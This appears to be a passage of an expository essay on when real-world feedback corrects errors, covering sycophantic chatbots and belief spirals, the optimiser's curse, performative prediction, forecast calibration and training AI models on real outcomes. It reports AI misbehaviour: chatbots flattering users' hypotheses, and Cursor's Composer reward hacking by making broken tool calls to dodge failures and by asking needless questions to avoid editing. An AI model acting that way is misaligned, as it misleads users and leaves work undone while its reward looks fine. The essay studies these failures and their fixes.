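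Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result. Let *p*(*h*) be a user's belief in each hypothesis *h*. The user states one hypothesis, chosen with the probability they give it, and the chatbot produces an example *d* that is typical of that hypothesis. If the user takes the example as evidence from the world, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(h \mid d)\,] = p(h)$$

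Users who keep receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis become more and more certain of it, but a large group of them is, on average, no closer to the truth than before. The proof holds even when the users are unbiased and the examples are true.

They tested this with 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle. The player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave further examples over three rounds.

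| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The clearest difference was between players given random examples and players using the default chatbot. Discovery rates did not differ statistically significantly between examples that fitted the player's guess and examples that contradicted it. Flattery alone does not seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result, because 11.8% of players found the rule with a chatbot that was told to praise them but not how to choose examples. The choice of examples probably mattered more than the tone. The puzzle is artificial, and people may respond differently when they discuss their health or politics.

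*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose opinion also affects what she hears next. She starts out giving a claim a 50% probability, and in each round she voices an opinion for or against it with the probability she currently gives that opinion. The bot either reports one of two relevant facts at random or picks whichever reply, true or false, best supports her stated opinion. She updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the bot is impartial. As she grows more confident, she voices the same view more often and so gets more support for it.

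The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a bot that always flattered the user. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot. A bot that made up facts without regard to the user's opinion caused fewer spirals.

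Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. A bot that could state only true facts caused fewer spirals, but it could still choose which facts to mention. A user who knew that the bot might flatter her, and estimated how often it did, was much less likely to spiral. She still spiralled more often than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she usually noticed the flattery. Combining the remedies did not eliminate the spirals, and the truthful bot misled this user more often than the bot that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

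The high rates in the simulation come from users who are "ideal Bayesians", as the title calls them, only in the sense that they reason perfectly from a false assumption about the bot. If a user starts at 50% and has a correct model of the bot, Bayes' rule implies that she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible.

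The realistic level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70% of replies, based on SycEval. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval's overall figure was 58.2%, but models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Real users may also reason less well than the simulated one. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

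### What an outside check adds

More agreement from the same chatbot cannot settle the woman's question about her headaches. She needs evidence that does not depend on what she has told the chatbot and that would probably be different if her suspicion were false.

A search can provide this only if the query does not assume the answer. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky's finding that people tend to search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give a more balanced picture. A chatbot that bases its search queries on the user's theory could return accurate sources and still mislead the user, as the truthful bot did in the simulation.

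Running a test has a similar weakness. In the number puzzle, trying 8, 10, 12 can't show whether the rule is "increases by 2" or "all even", because the sequence fits both. Trying 2, 8, 14 can, because it fits only "all even". The player's hopes don't affect the result, but the player has to choose a test that the favoured theory could fail.

A second person can suggest a test or an explanation that neither the user nor the chatbot has considered. This works best if they hear the question before they hear the user's theory. Starting a new chat without mentioning the theory is a weaker check, because the same model may repeat its mistakes.

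*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and found that the effect in its title developed over time. People who get used to an agreeable chatbot may therefore become less willing to ask anyone else when they most need an outside opinion.

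## Which errors feedback from the world corrects, and which it leaves

Even a perfectly accurate outside check can fail to correct a false belief. The people who hold the belief may never see the result, may blame it on something else, or may have helped cause it.

### What a result has to be like

Rain forecasting is close to the ideal case for feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, and the result is hard to misread. The forecaster sees the result whatever the forecast was, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

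Learning can fail when any of these features is missing. A doctor who refers a patient elsewhere may never hear the diagnosis. An investor who waits ten years for a result has made many other decisions by then and can't easily tell which one mattered. The customers in the shopping study who bought nothing got no feedback on that choice. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

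### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a company compares ten projects that are all worth 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it will usually pick one that it has overestimated. On average, the highest estimate will be 1.54.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

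$$\hat{v}_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; \hat{v}_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{best}}$$

Here *v* is an option's true value and *v̂* is its estimated value. The chosen option has the highest *v̂* and the best option has the highest *v*, so the inequality always holds. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero.

With two equal options, the average overestimate is 0.56, and with four it is 1.03. It is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then easier to pick out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

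| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper printed 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error, so the problem is more persistent than the paper's first readers would have thought.

Errors that the options share do less harm. Suppose two projects are equally good, each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with even odds, and the company picks the project with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen project's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates rest on the same guess about oil prices, both are too high or both are too low, and choosing between them adds no bias.

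Feedback corrects this kind of error fairly well. Once the company starts the project, its results are new evidence that did not influence the choice, so on average they reflect the project's true value. A single project can still succeed or fail by luck. Smith and Winkler observed that decision makers typically never learn an option's true value, so the bias appears only as average disappointment over many decisions.

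The company can also correct its estimates in advance. Suppose the projects' true values and the errors in the estimates both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates will then average about 2.18, but the project behind it will be worth only about 1.09 on average, so the company should halve every estimate. Halving them all doesn't change which project it chooses. If some estimates were noisier than others, though, those would need a larger correction, and the choice could change. Ben-Haim objects that the company has to know how much true values vary, which it often doesn't. A record of how far previously chosen projects fell short of their estimates would help.

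Choosing the highest-scoring of several AI answers, as in best-of-*N* selection, has the same effect. The winning answer's score tends to be too high for its quality, even if the reward model has no systematic bias.

### Pessimism that nobody tests

In the example of ten worthless projects, the estimates average zero overall, so the nine rejected projects look worth about −0.17 on average. That error is smaller than the winner's, but the company will never discover it without trying those projects.

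Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

Suppose the meals at a new café are equally likely to score +1 or −1, so on average it is as good as a diner's usual place. A diner whose first meal scores −1 doesn't return and keeps believing the café is bad. A diner whose first meal scores +1 returns often enough to learn that the café is average. The first group's belief stays at −1 and the second group's falls to 0, so the average belief ends up at −0.5, even though no diner reasoned badly from the meals they ate.

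If the scores were +2 and −2 instead, the average belief would be −1. More variable options therefore get worse reputations, even when they are just as good on average. Denrell and March suggest that people and organisations who seem averse to risk or change may simply have learned this way.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that sampling an option less after a bad impression is enough to bias beliefs against it, even if people don't avoid it completely. Suppose a diner's first meal at a café is equally likely to score −1 or +1, and later meals average 0. Diners return once after a bad first meal and nine times after a good one, then average all their scores. The disappointed diners end up at −0.5 on average and the pleased ones at +0.1, so the average belief is −0.2, below the café's true average of 0.

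The solution is to try some options that look bad, or to get information from people who have tried them. Both give up some immediate reward each time, so a system that maximises immediate reward has no incentive to do either. A similar problem kept Arora and colleagues' models answering "I don't know" nearly every time.

### When experience makes a belief worse

Someone who keeps acting and seeing clear results can still move further from the truth. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who overrates one thing, usually their own ability, and learns about everything else by Bayes' rule.

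Consider a manager who has to decide how much work to delegate. In a simple version of their model, the team's average output is

$$\text{output} = a + \varphi - k\,|e - \varphi|$$

where *a* is the manager's ability, *φ* is the colleagues' ability and *e* is how much the manager delegates. The right amount to delegate is *φ*, and each unit of error costs *k*. Let both abilities really be 0 and *k* be 0.8. The manager is right about the colleagues at first but is certain that *a* is 1.

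The manager starts by delegating the right amount and expects an output of 1, but the team produces 0. The manager concludes that the colleagues are falling short. A *φ* of −0.56 would explain the output of 0. If company rules fixed the amount of delegation, the error would not grow or do further harm.

But if the manager can respond to the new belief, the manager delegates less. Output then falls to −0.44 instead of the +0.44 the manager now expected, so the colleagues seem even worse. If the manager lets the results settle before each adjustment, the estimate of the colleagues goes from −0.56 to −1.05, then −1.49, and eventually approaches −5. At −5, the manager expects an output of −4 and the team produces exactly that on average, so the manager can't tell from the results that the beliefs behind the forecast are wrong.

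The final error is 1/(1 − *k*), so the manager ends up further from the truth when the decision matters more. If *k* were 0.5, the estimate would stop at −2, and if it were 0.9, at −10. Underconfidence is much less harmful. A manager who believed that *a* was −1 would be pleasantly surprised, overrate the colleagues and delegate too much. The resulting losses would lower the estimate of them, which would settle only 0.56 too high.

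The argument depends on the manager never revising the belief about *a*. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people resist lowering their opinion of themselves. They also show that a manager who starts out unsure, but always sees their own contribution as larger than it was, reaches the same outcome. However, if output depends only on the manager's effort and the team's combined ability, the manager's decisions become optimal, because underrating the colleagues exactly cancels out overrating oneself, just as two errors cancelled out for the walker who reached the well.

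*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test that supports the theory. Letting biased participants experiment and gather new information did not improve their beliefs and in some cases made them worse.

A separate measurement of the overrated quantity would help this manager, for example by having the manager do a task alone, but more results of the same kind won't. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users had much the same problem with their false assumption about the chatbot.

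### Predictions that affect the outcome

Unlike weather forecasts, many predictions affect what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gives the mathematical framework. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of outcomes once people are using a model *θ*, and let *ℓ* be the loss from a bad prediction. The performative risk is the average loss when we count the model's own effect on the world:

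$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it has produced. Optimal and stable models can be very different.

Suppose a school forecasts each pupil's chance of passing an exam, and teachers give more attention to pupils with higher forecasts. For a group of similar pupils who all get the forecast *q*, let the share who pass be

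$$p = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

If the school starts by forecasting 80%, 68% pass. It corrects the forecast to 68%, and 61% pass. The forecast keeps falling until it reaches 50%, when exactly half of the pupils pass. The forecast is then calibrated, so the school has no reason to change it, although it was never inevitable that half of these pupils would fail.

The Brier score makes the problem clearer:

| Forecast | Pupils who pass | Expected Brier score |
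|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A lower score is better, so by correcting its errors, the school reached the forecast with the worst score of any it could have given. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows more generally that methods for finding a stable model can converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

The table also shows a limit of proper scoring rules. The proof that honest reporting gives the best average score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. When it does, a forecaster can improve the score by making the outcome more predictable. The school would score equally well by forecasting 0% or 100%, so rewarding accuracy gives it no reason to choose 100%, even though four times as many pupils would then pass.

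Some situations have more than one stable forecast. Imagine a bank with a 10% chance of failing if most people expect it to survive, and a 90% chance if most expect it to fail. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would be calibrated if people believed it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions no efficient test can tell from the true outcomes. The paper also raises doubt about their value, because passing this kind of test doesn't imply that a different prediction would have led to worse results.

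The school can test whether its forecasts affect results by changing some of them at random. It could withhold the forecast from the teachers of some randomly chosen pupils, or raise it for others. If pupils with raised forecasts pass more often than similar pupils whose forecasts were left alone, the school knows that its forecasts have been influencing the results. It can't learn this from ordinary records, however long it keeps them, if similar pupils always get the same forecast.

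### The record of forecasters and physicians

American weather forecasters are the classic example of people learning well from good feedback. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports experiments with forecasters in four Weather Service offices. A later review, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977), covers routine forecasts as well as experiments, and concludes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities of rain and of high and low temperatures.

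The forecasts were also informative. A skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on the base rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of always stating the base rate}}$$

In a sample of National Weather Service forecasts that Murphy and Winkler analysed in 1977, the skill score was about 31%, meaning the forecasters' error was nearly a third lower than if they had given the same probability every day.

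Physicians did far worse. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians at a clinic to estimate the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and used chest X-rays to find out which patients had it. When the physicians put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

Feedback may explain the difference between forecasters and physicians. Forecasters predict the same kind of event every day, write down a number and soon learn the result. Physicians rarely write down a probability, and they don't X-ray every patient with a cough. When a patient recovers after taking an antibiotic, the recovery can seem to confirm the diagnosis, even though most coughs get better without one.

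Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. The hot stove effect would predict the opposite error, estimates that are too low, because a physician who suspects pneumonia orders an X-ray and finds out if the suspicion was wrong, while one who doesn't suspect it may never learn of a missed case. Missing a case of pneumonia is also much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so the physicians may have given high estimates partly to justify caution. And they weren't used to giving numbers, so some of the error may have been in how they expressed their judgement.

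### Why The Weather Channel forecast too much rain

Daily feedback doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of The Weather Channel's forecasts with what happened at 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

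On average, the same-day forecasts gave a 23.2% chance of rain, and it rained 18.0% of the time. Most of this excess came from the company's 4,930 forecasts of 20%, which implied about 715 more cases of rain than occurred. The net excess for all same-day forecasts was about 900. A small part of the gap may come from the method, because Bickel and Kim counted only rain that fell after they collected each forecast, which shortened the day in some time zones.

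A popular explanation is that people blame the forecaster when unexpected rain spoils a picnic but are pleased by unexpected sun, so a broadcaster does better by exaggerating small chances of rain. If so, one kind of error is worse for the broadcaster than the other, as it is for the walker who flees from every rustle. Nate Silver made this explanation well known in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), where he quotes Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, as saying that the company would probably be in trouble if its forecasts were unbiased.

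Rose also advised Bickel and Kim, but they don't mention audiences in their paper and suggest that the software was the cause. The company's forecasters changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probability of rain directly. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as almost the same.

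The two explanations lead us to expect somewhat different patterns:

- **Size of the forecast.** The software explains why the errors were concentrated below about 30%. A fear of complaints could also inflate small probabilities, but then we might expect the company to avoid saying 0%. It did so on a quarter of same-day forecasts.
- **Season.** The same-day excess was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year. People have more picnics to spoil in summer, which fits the audience explanation. But summer also has more isolated thunderstorms, so forecasters may have used the editing program more.
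- **Days ahead.** Forecasters rarely edited anything beyond six days, yet the average excess was 5.2 points eight days ahead, the same as for the same day. At seven days, the forecasts were 1.5 points too *low*. Neither the editing program nor a forecaster's fear of complaints explains this, so the computer models must have had errors of their own.

Later data weaken the case for a general bias towards rain. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analysed almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In six south-eastern states, it rained 17% of the time when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance, and 52% of the time when it forecast 40%. These figures combine forecasts for one to nine days ahead, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5.5%. But a company that always feared unexpected rain would be unlikely to forecast 40% when the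 chance was 52%. The National Weather Service has no advertisers to please, but its forecasts for three days ahead were also biased, by an average of 6 percentage points too low.

The software therefore seems the more likely direct cause of the excess at 20%, while the audience may explain why the company tolerated it. Concern for appearances probably did lead the company to avoid forecasting 50%, which may sound to viewers like no forecast at all. Eight days ahead, it forecast 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95. An extended abstract by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, attributes results like this to the company's policies and tools. To separate the explanations, researchers would need the probabilities from before and after each edit. If forecasters raised them more before holiday weekends than before working days with similar weather,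 the audience would be the more likely cause.

Whatever caused the error, viewers would have had trouble noticing it, because a dry day is the expected result after a 20% forecast. By the standard that Bickel and Kim used, a rain frequency of 5.5% is clearly inconsistent with 20% only after about 50 such forecasts, and it takes roughly six months of daily forecasts for one town to produce that many. The company's website kept no archive, so Bickel and Kim had to record the forecasts every day. Outcomes correct a probability only if someone keeps the forecasts and compares them with what happened.

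### How wanting to seem reliable distorts reports

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that when an audience cannot tell good sources from bad ones, a source may lean towards what the audience already believes, even if the audience wants only the truth.

Suppose a town thinks there is a 70% chance that a factory has polluted its river. A newspaper investigates and reports either that the factory did or that it didn't. The newspaper is either excellent, and always finds and reports the truth, or ordinary, with findings that are right 80% of the time. Readers initially think the two are equally likely. The newspaper wants them to conclude that it is excellent. They may later learn whether the factory polluted the river.

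If an ordinary newspaper is honest, it reports pollution with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

An excellent newspaper reports pollution with probability 0.70. A report of pollution is therefore slightly more typical of an excellent newspaper, and it raises readers' confidence that the newspaper is excellent from 50% to 53%. A report of no pollution lowers it to 44%. The readers are reasoning correctly, because a surprising report is more likely to be a mistake.

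This gives an ordinary newspaper a reason to report pollution when it finds none. Readers expect some false reports, so they give less credit for reports that match their beliefs. If readers never learn the truth, the ordinary newspaper ends up reporting pollution in 21% of the cases where it finds none. Both kinds of newspaper then report pollution 70% of the time, so readers can't learn anything from a report about which kind they are reading.

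If readers sometimes learn the truth, a single mistake they discover proves that the newspaper is ordinary, because an excellent newspaper is never wrong. A newspaper that has found no pollution is 63% likely to be right, after allowing for the town's 70%. It is therefore more likely to be caught in a mistake if it reports pollution than if it reports none, and it has to weigh this risk against the benefit of agreeing with its readers.

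| How often readers learn the truth | Findings of no pollution that the newspaper reverses | Its accuracy when there was no pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 21% | 63% |
| 20% of the time | 11% | 71% |
| 38% of the time or more | None | 80% |

In this example, an ordinary newspaper does best by being honest even if readers learn the truth in only about two cases out of five. If they never learn the truth, the newspaper misreports more often when their prior belief is stronger. It reverses 9% of the findings that contradict their belief when they think pollution is 60% likely, and 29% when they think it is 75% likely. If they think it is 50% likely, they favour neither answer, so the newspaper has no belief to slant its reports towards.

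Overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect this. Without feedback, the ordinary newspaper's accuracy drops only from 80% to 78%, because leaning towards the readers' beliefs makes it more accurate when they are right. The loss is in the cases where the readers are wrong and most need the newspaper.

The model also predicts that competition between independent newspapers can reduce the bias, since one newspaper's report may expose another's mistake. Competition helps less if the newspapers copy each other. The model assumes that readers care only about the truth. If they enjoy having their views confirmed, they may forgive mistakes that support those views, and feedback will have less effect.

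Leaning towards viewers' expectations doesn't explain why The Weather Channel forecast too much rain. It rained on only about a fifth of the days, so most viewers would have expected a dry day, and a broadcaster that leaned their way would have forecast too little rain. The audience can explain the excess only if viewers dislike one kind of error more than the other.

The reasoning applies more directly to people who rate AI answers. Raters who want accurate answers but can't check them have good reason to trust an answer more when it fits what they already believe. Their ratings can therefore reward agreement even if none of them enjoys flattery. Showing raters the right answer before they rate would remove this effect, at least on questions where someone can establish that answer, but telling them to value accuracy won't.

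## Training and updating models on real outcomes

If people rate advice after learning how it turned out, their ratings can reflect the facts. But then someone has to suffer the consequences of bad advice first, and the results may take months to appear. Researchers have therefore tried to get most of the benefit from simulated consequences, or from a small number of real ones.

### Rating after the consequences

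Liang and colleagues trained some shopping chatbots on ratings given at the end of the chat, and others with a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In RLHS, the simulated customer decides whether to buy, then judges the chatbot only after a simulation shows whether the product met their requirement.

The researchers scored each customer's true utility from −1 to 1. An unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase counts as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers the score. These are the results for Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction ratings on the same scale:

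| When the simulated customer judged the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction climbed during training while true utility fell below zero. With ratings after simulated consequences, both rose.

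A simulated outcome can replace a real one in training even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, and a customer will buy it if the chatbot claims otherwise. An immediate rating might be +1 for the false claim and 0 for the truth. Now suppose the rating comes after a simulator reports how the purchase turned out, and the simulator is right 80% of the time. Pleased buyers give +1 and disappointed ones −1, so the false claim averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while the truth still gets 0. Leaving the chat out of the simulator's prompt keeps its mistakes from depending on what the chatbot told the customer, so they reduce the advantage of honesty without reversing it.

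The simulator still has to be fairly accurate. If it were right about such televisions only 40% of the time, the false claim would earn +0.2 and training would favour it. As Liang and colleagues argue, the chatbot has no incentive to distort a simulator that it can't influence, but it could still learn to recommend whichever products the simulator overrates, which is another case of the optimiser's curse.

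Their theory also covers consequences that arrive over time. If the evaluator sees *N* further steps, the error in comparing the value of two answers is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where each step's reward lies between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, and *γ* is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If *γ* is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when *N* is 0 and falls below 1 when *N* is 21. It falls only because the formula discounts later events. The guarantee is no help with a harm that takes twenty years to appear and matters just as much then.

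In the study with real people, 200 participants used chatbots based on Llama-3-8b in ten shopping scenarios.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at the end of the chat | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat, so a company that compared them on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that served its customers better. Higher ratings were correlated with better purchases for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation for the other one.

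Shopping is an easy case for this method because whether the purchase was a mistake depends on one fact, and the simulation has to look only one step ahead. Liang and colleagues say that advice with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation. Participants could ask only about the required feature and the price, and they read answers the chatbot had generated in advance.

### Checking a learned reward against real runs

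A model used in training as a substitute for real outcomes can become less reliable as training goes on, because training keeps shifting towards whatever the model overrates. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reliability is lost and how much real evidence it takes to limit the loss.

Researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose better ways of training other language models, for example with a different optimiser. A proposal's true value is how much it improves the new model's predictions of unseen text. Measuring this requires training the new model, which can take about 45 hours on a high-end GPU. A typical reinforcement learning run would need about 25,600 such tests, costing over $16 million.

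The researchers used another language model, GPT-6 Sol, to predict the results instead. It read the records of 100 real experiments and estimated the gain from each new proposal, and these estimates served as the reward. At three points in the training, they ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the measured results to its records. They never retrained the predictor itself.

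They compared this with a version in which the predictor kept its original 100 records throughout. By step 96, that predictor overestimated the reward by about 2.0 on a scale where rewards can't exceed 6 before a small bonus for variety. The predictor with updated records overestimated it by 0.85 at that step, and by 0.17 at step 128, after a fourth update.

The fixed predictor also became worse at telling good proposals from bad ones. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but by step 128 this had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected from chance. In one case, it predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from a change of optimiser that caused a loss of 1.46. Training with the fixed records raised that change's share of the proposals for one family of models from 30% to 79%. In the other version, the first update included a real test of the change, and the change's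 share fell to 8%.

This took few real experiments. Between steps 40 and 96, the predictor scored over 14,000 proposals, while the researchers added only 69 results. The run had used 200 real experiments by step 96, including the original 100, and the extra update brought the total to 236.

Which proposals the researchers tested also mattered. In real runs on new tasks, testing the top-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.06 (in thousandths of a bit per byte of text), compared with 10.84 for testing current proposals picked at random. The top-rated proposals are worth testing because they are the most likely to be overestimated (the optimiser's curse) and because training is about to favour them. But giving the predictor 100 extra random records at the start, with no later updates, produced a gain of 14.76. Random testing during training should have done at least as well, so chance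 probably accounts for some of the difference.

Testing only the favourites can cause the hot stove effect, because nobody runs the good proposals that the predictor underrates. By step 128, the predictor's estimates were nearly right on average, with the overestimate down to 0.17, but even with updated records it picked the better of two proposals only 61% of the time. That accuracy was enough for training to work. The trained model's average gain was 17.06, compared with 6.51 for GPT-6 Sol and −7.94 for the same model before training.

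### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, takes its reward from people using the product. It first did this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

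$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent when *p* is below 25%. This has the same form as the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend, except that the user's acceptance takes the place of truth. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly learned to withhold the ones they would have rejected.

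Cursor now trains Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, adjusts the model, and releases the new version if tests show no serious decline. Cursor reports, without margins of error, that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5 the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

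The training also produced two reward hacks. In one, the model exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor used to discard any example with a broken call, and the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples don't directly affect training, so the habit probably grew because training made failed attempts less likely but didn't do the same for broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

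The other hack was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write, so on risky tasks it learned to ask the user for clarification instead of editing. Questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward pushed the model to stop asking and start work, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Both hacks resemble the behavior of Arora and colleagues' models that answered "I don't know" nearly every time, because in each case the model had found a response that carried no penalty.

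Jackson and colleagues say that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, since a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users want the job done. The two cases clearly show the risk but are weaker evidence that users limit it. The company's monitoring caught the needless questions, and it's unclear from the account who first noticed the broken calls. Users may well have been annoyed by both, but if their annoyance had lowered the reward enough, neither hack would have raised the model's reward. Jackson and colleagues also assume that the reward "truly captures what users want", which is false whenever a model can hack it.

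The claim is more convincing for faults that users can see. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a question knows at once that the work isn't done, and Cursor can correct the problem quickly because it releases a new version every few hours. But feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, before most subtle bugs appear. If a bug is found after a month, Cursor may already have updated the model over 140 times. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence than a user's first reaction, but code with a security flaw can stay in place for years because nobody has found the flaw.

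Cursor is also reporting on its own product, and its published gains are in the same kind of user reactions that the training rewards. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness. A stronger test would record which version wrote each piece of code, then compare the versions on bugs and reversals months later. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its models take on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work.

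### Keeping the failures

Cursor's first hack came from discarding failures. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) found that discarding them can also damage calibration in a small model that sorts messages to a bank into one of ten categories. The model gives each category a probability. Once a system like this is in use, the company usually learns only whether the chosen category was right, for example because a customer reopens a ticket. Companies commonly train the model further on the successes and discard the rest.

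Yuan's alternative uses both. If the model gave the chosen category probability *p* and the result was *r* (1 for right, 0 for wrong), training reduces (*r* − *p*)², the Brier score of that one choice. These are the results after 5,000 recorded choices:

| What the model learned from | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 85.1% | 0.063 |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 0.078 |
| Successes and failures | 93.1% | 0.025 |
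| The right category for every message | 94.6% | 0.022 |

Training on successes raised accuracy but made calibration worse. If the bank acted automatically on every answer with at least 95% confidence, it would act on 91.6% of answers after training on successes, and about 6% of those would be wrong. After a run that included failures, it would act on 74.3% of answers, and 1.4% of those would be wrong.

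The failures also provided information that the successes could not. When recording the data, the system sampled its choices from the model's own probabilities 90% of the time and from all the categories equally the other 10%, which is a small-scale version of the remedy for the hot stove effect. More than half of the failures came from categories that were not the model's first choice, so the model got evidence about options the system would not otherwise have tried.

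Real feedback contains mistakes, and Yuan tested this by reversing some of the recorded results. If a share *f* of results is wrong, a model that fits them will state the probability of a *recorded* success. To recover the true probability, we have to calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}$$

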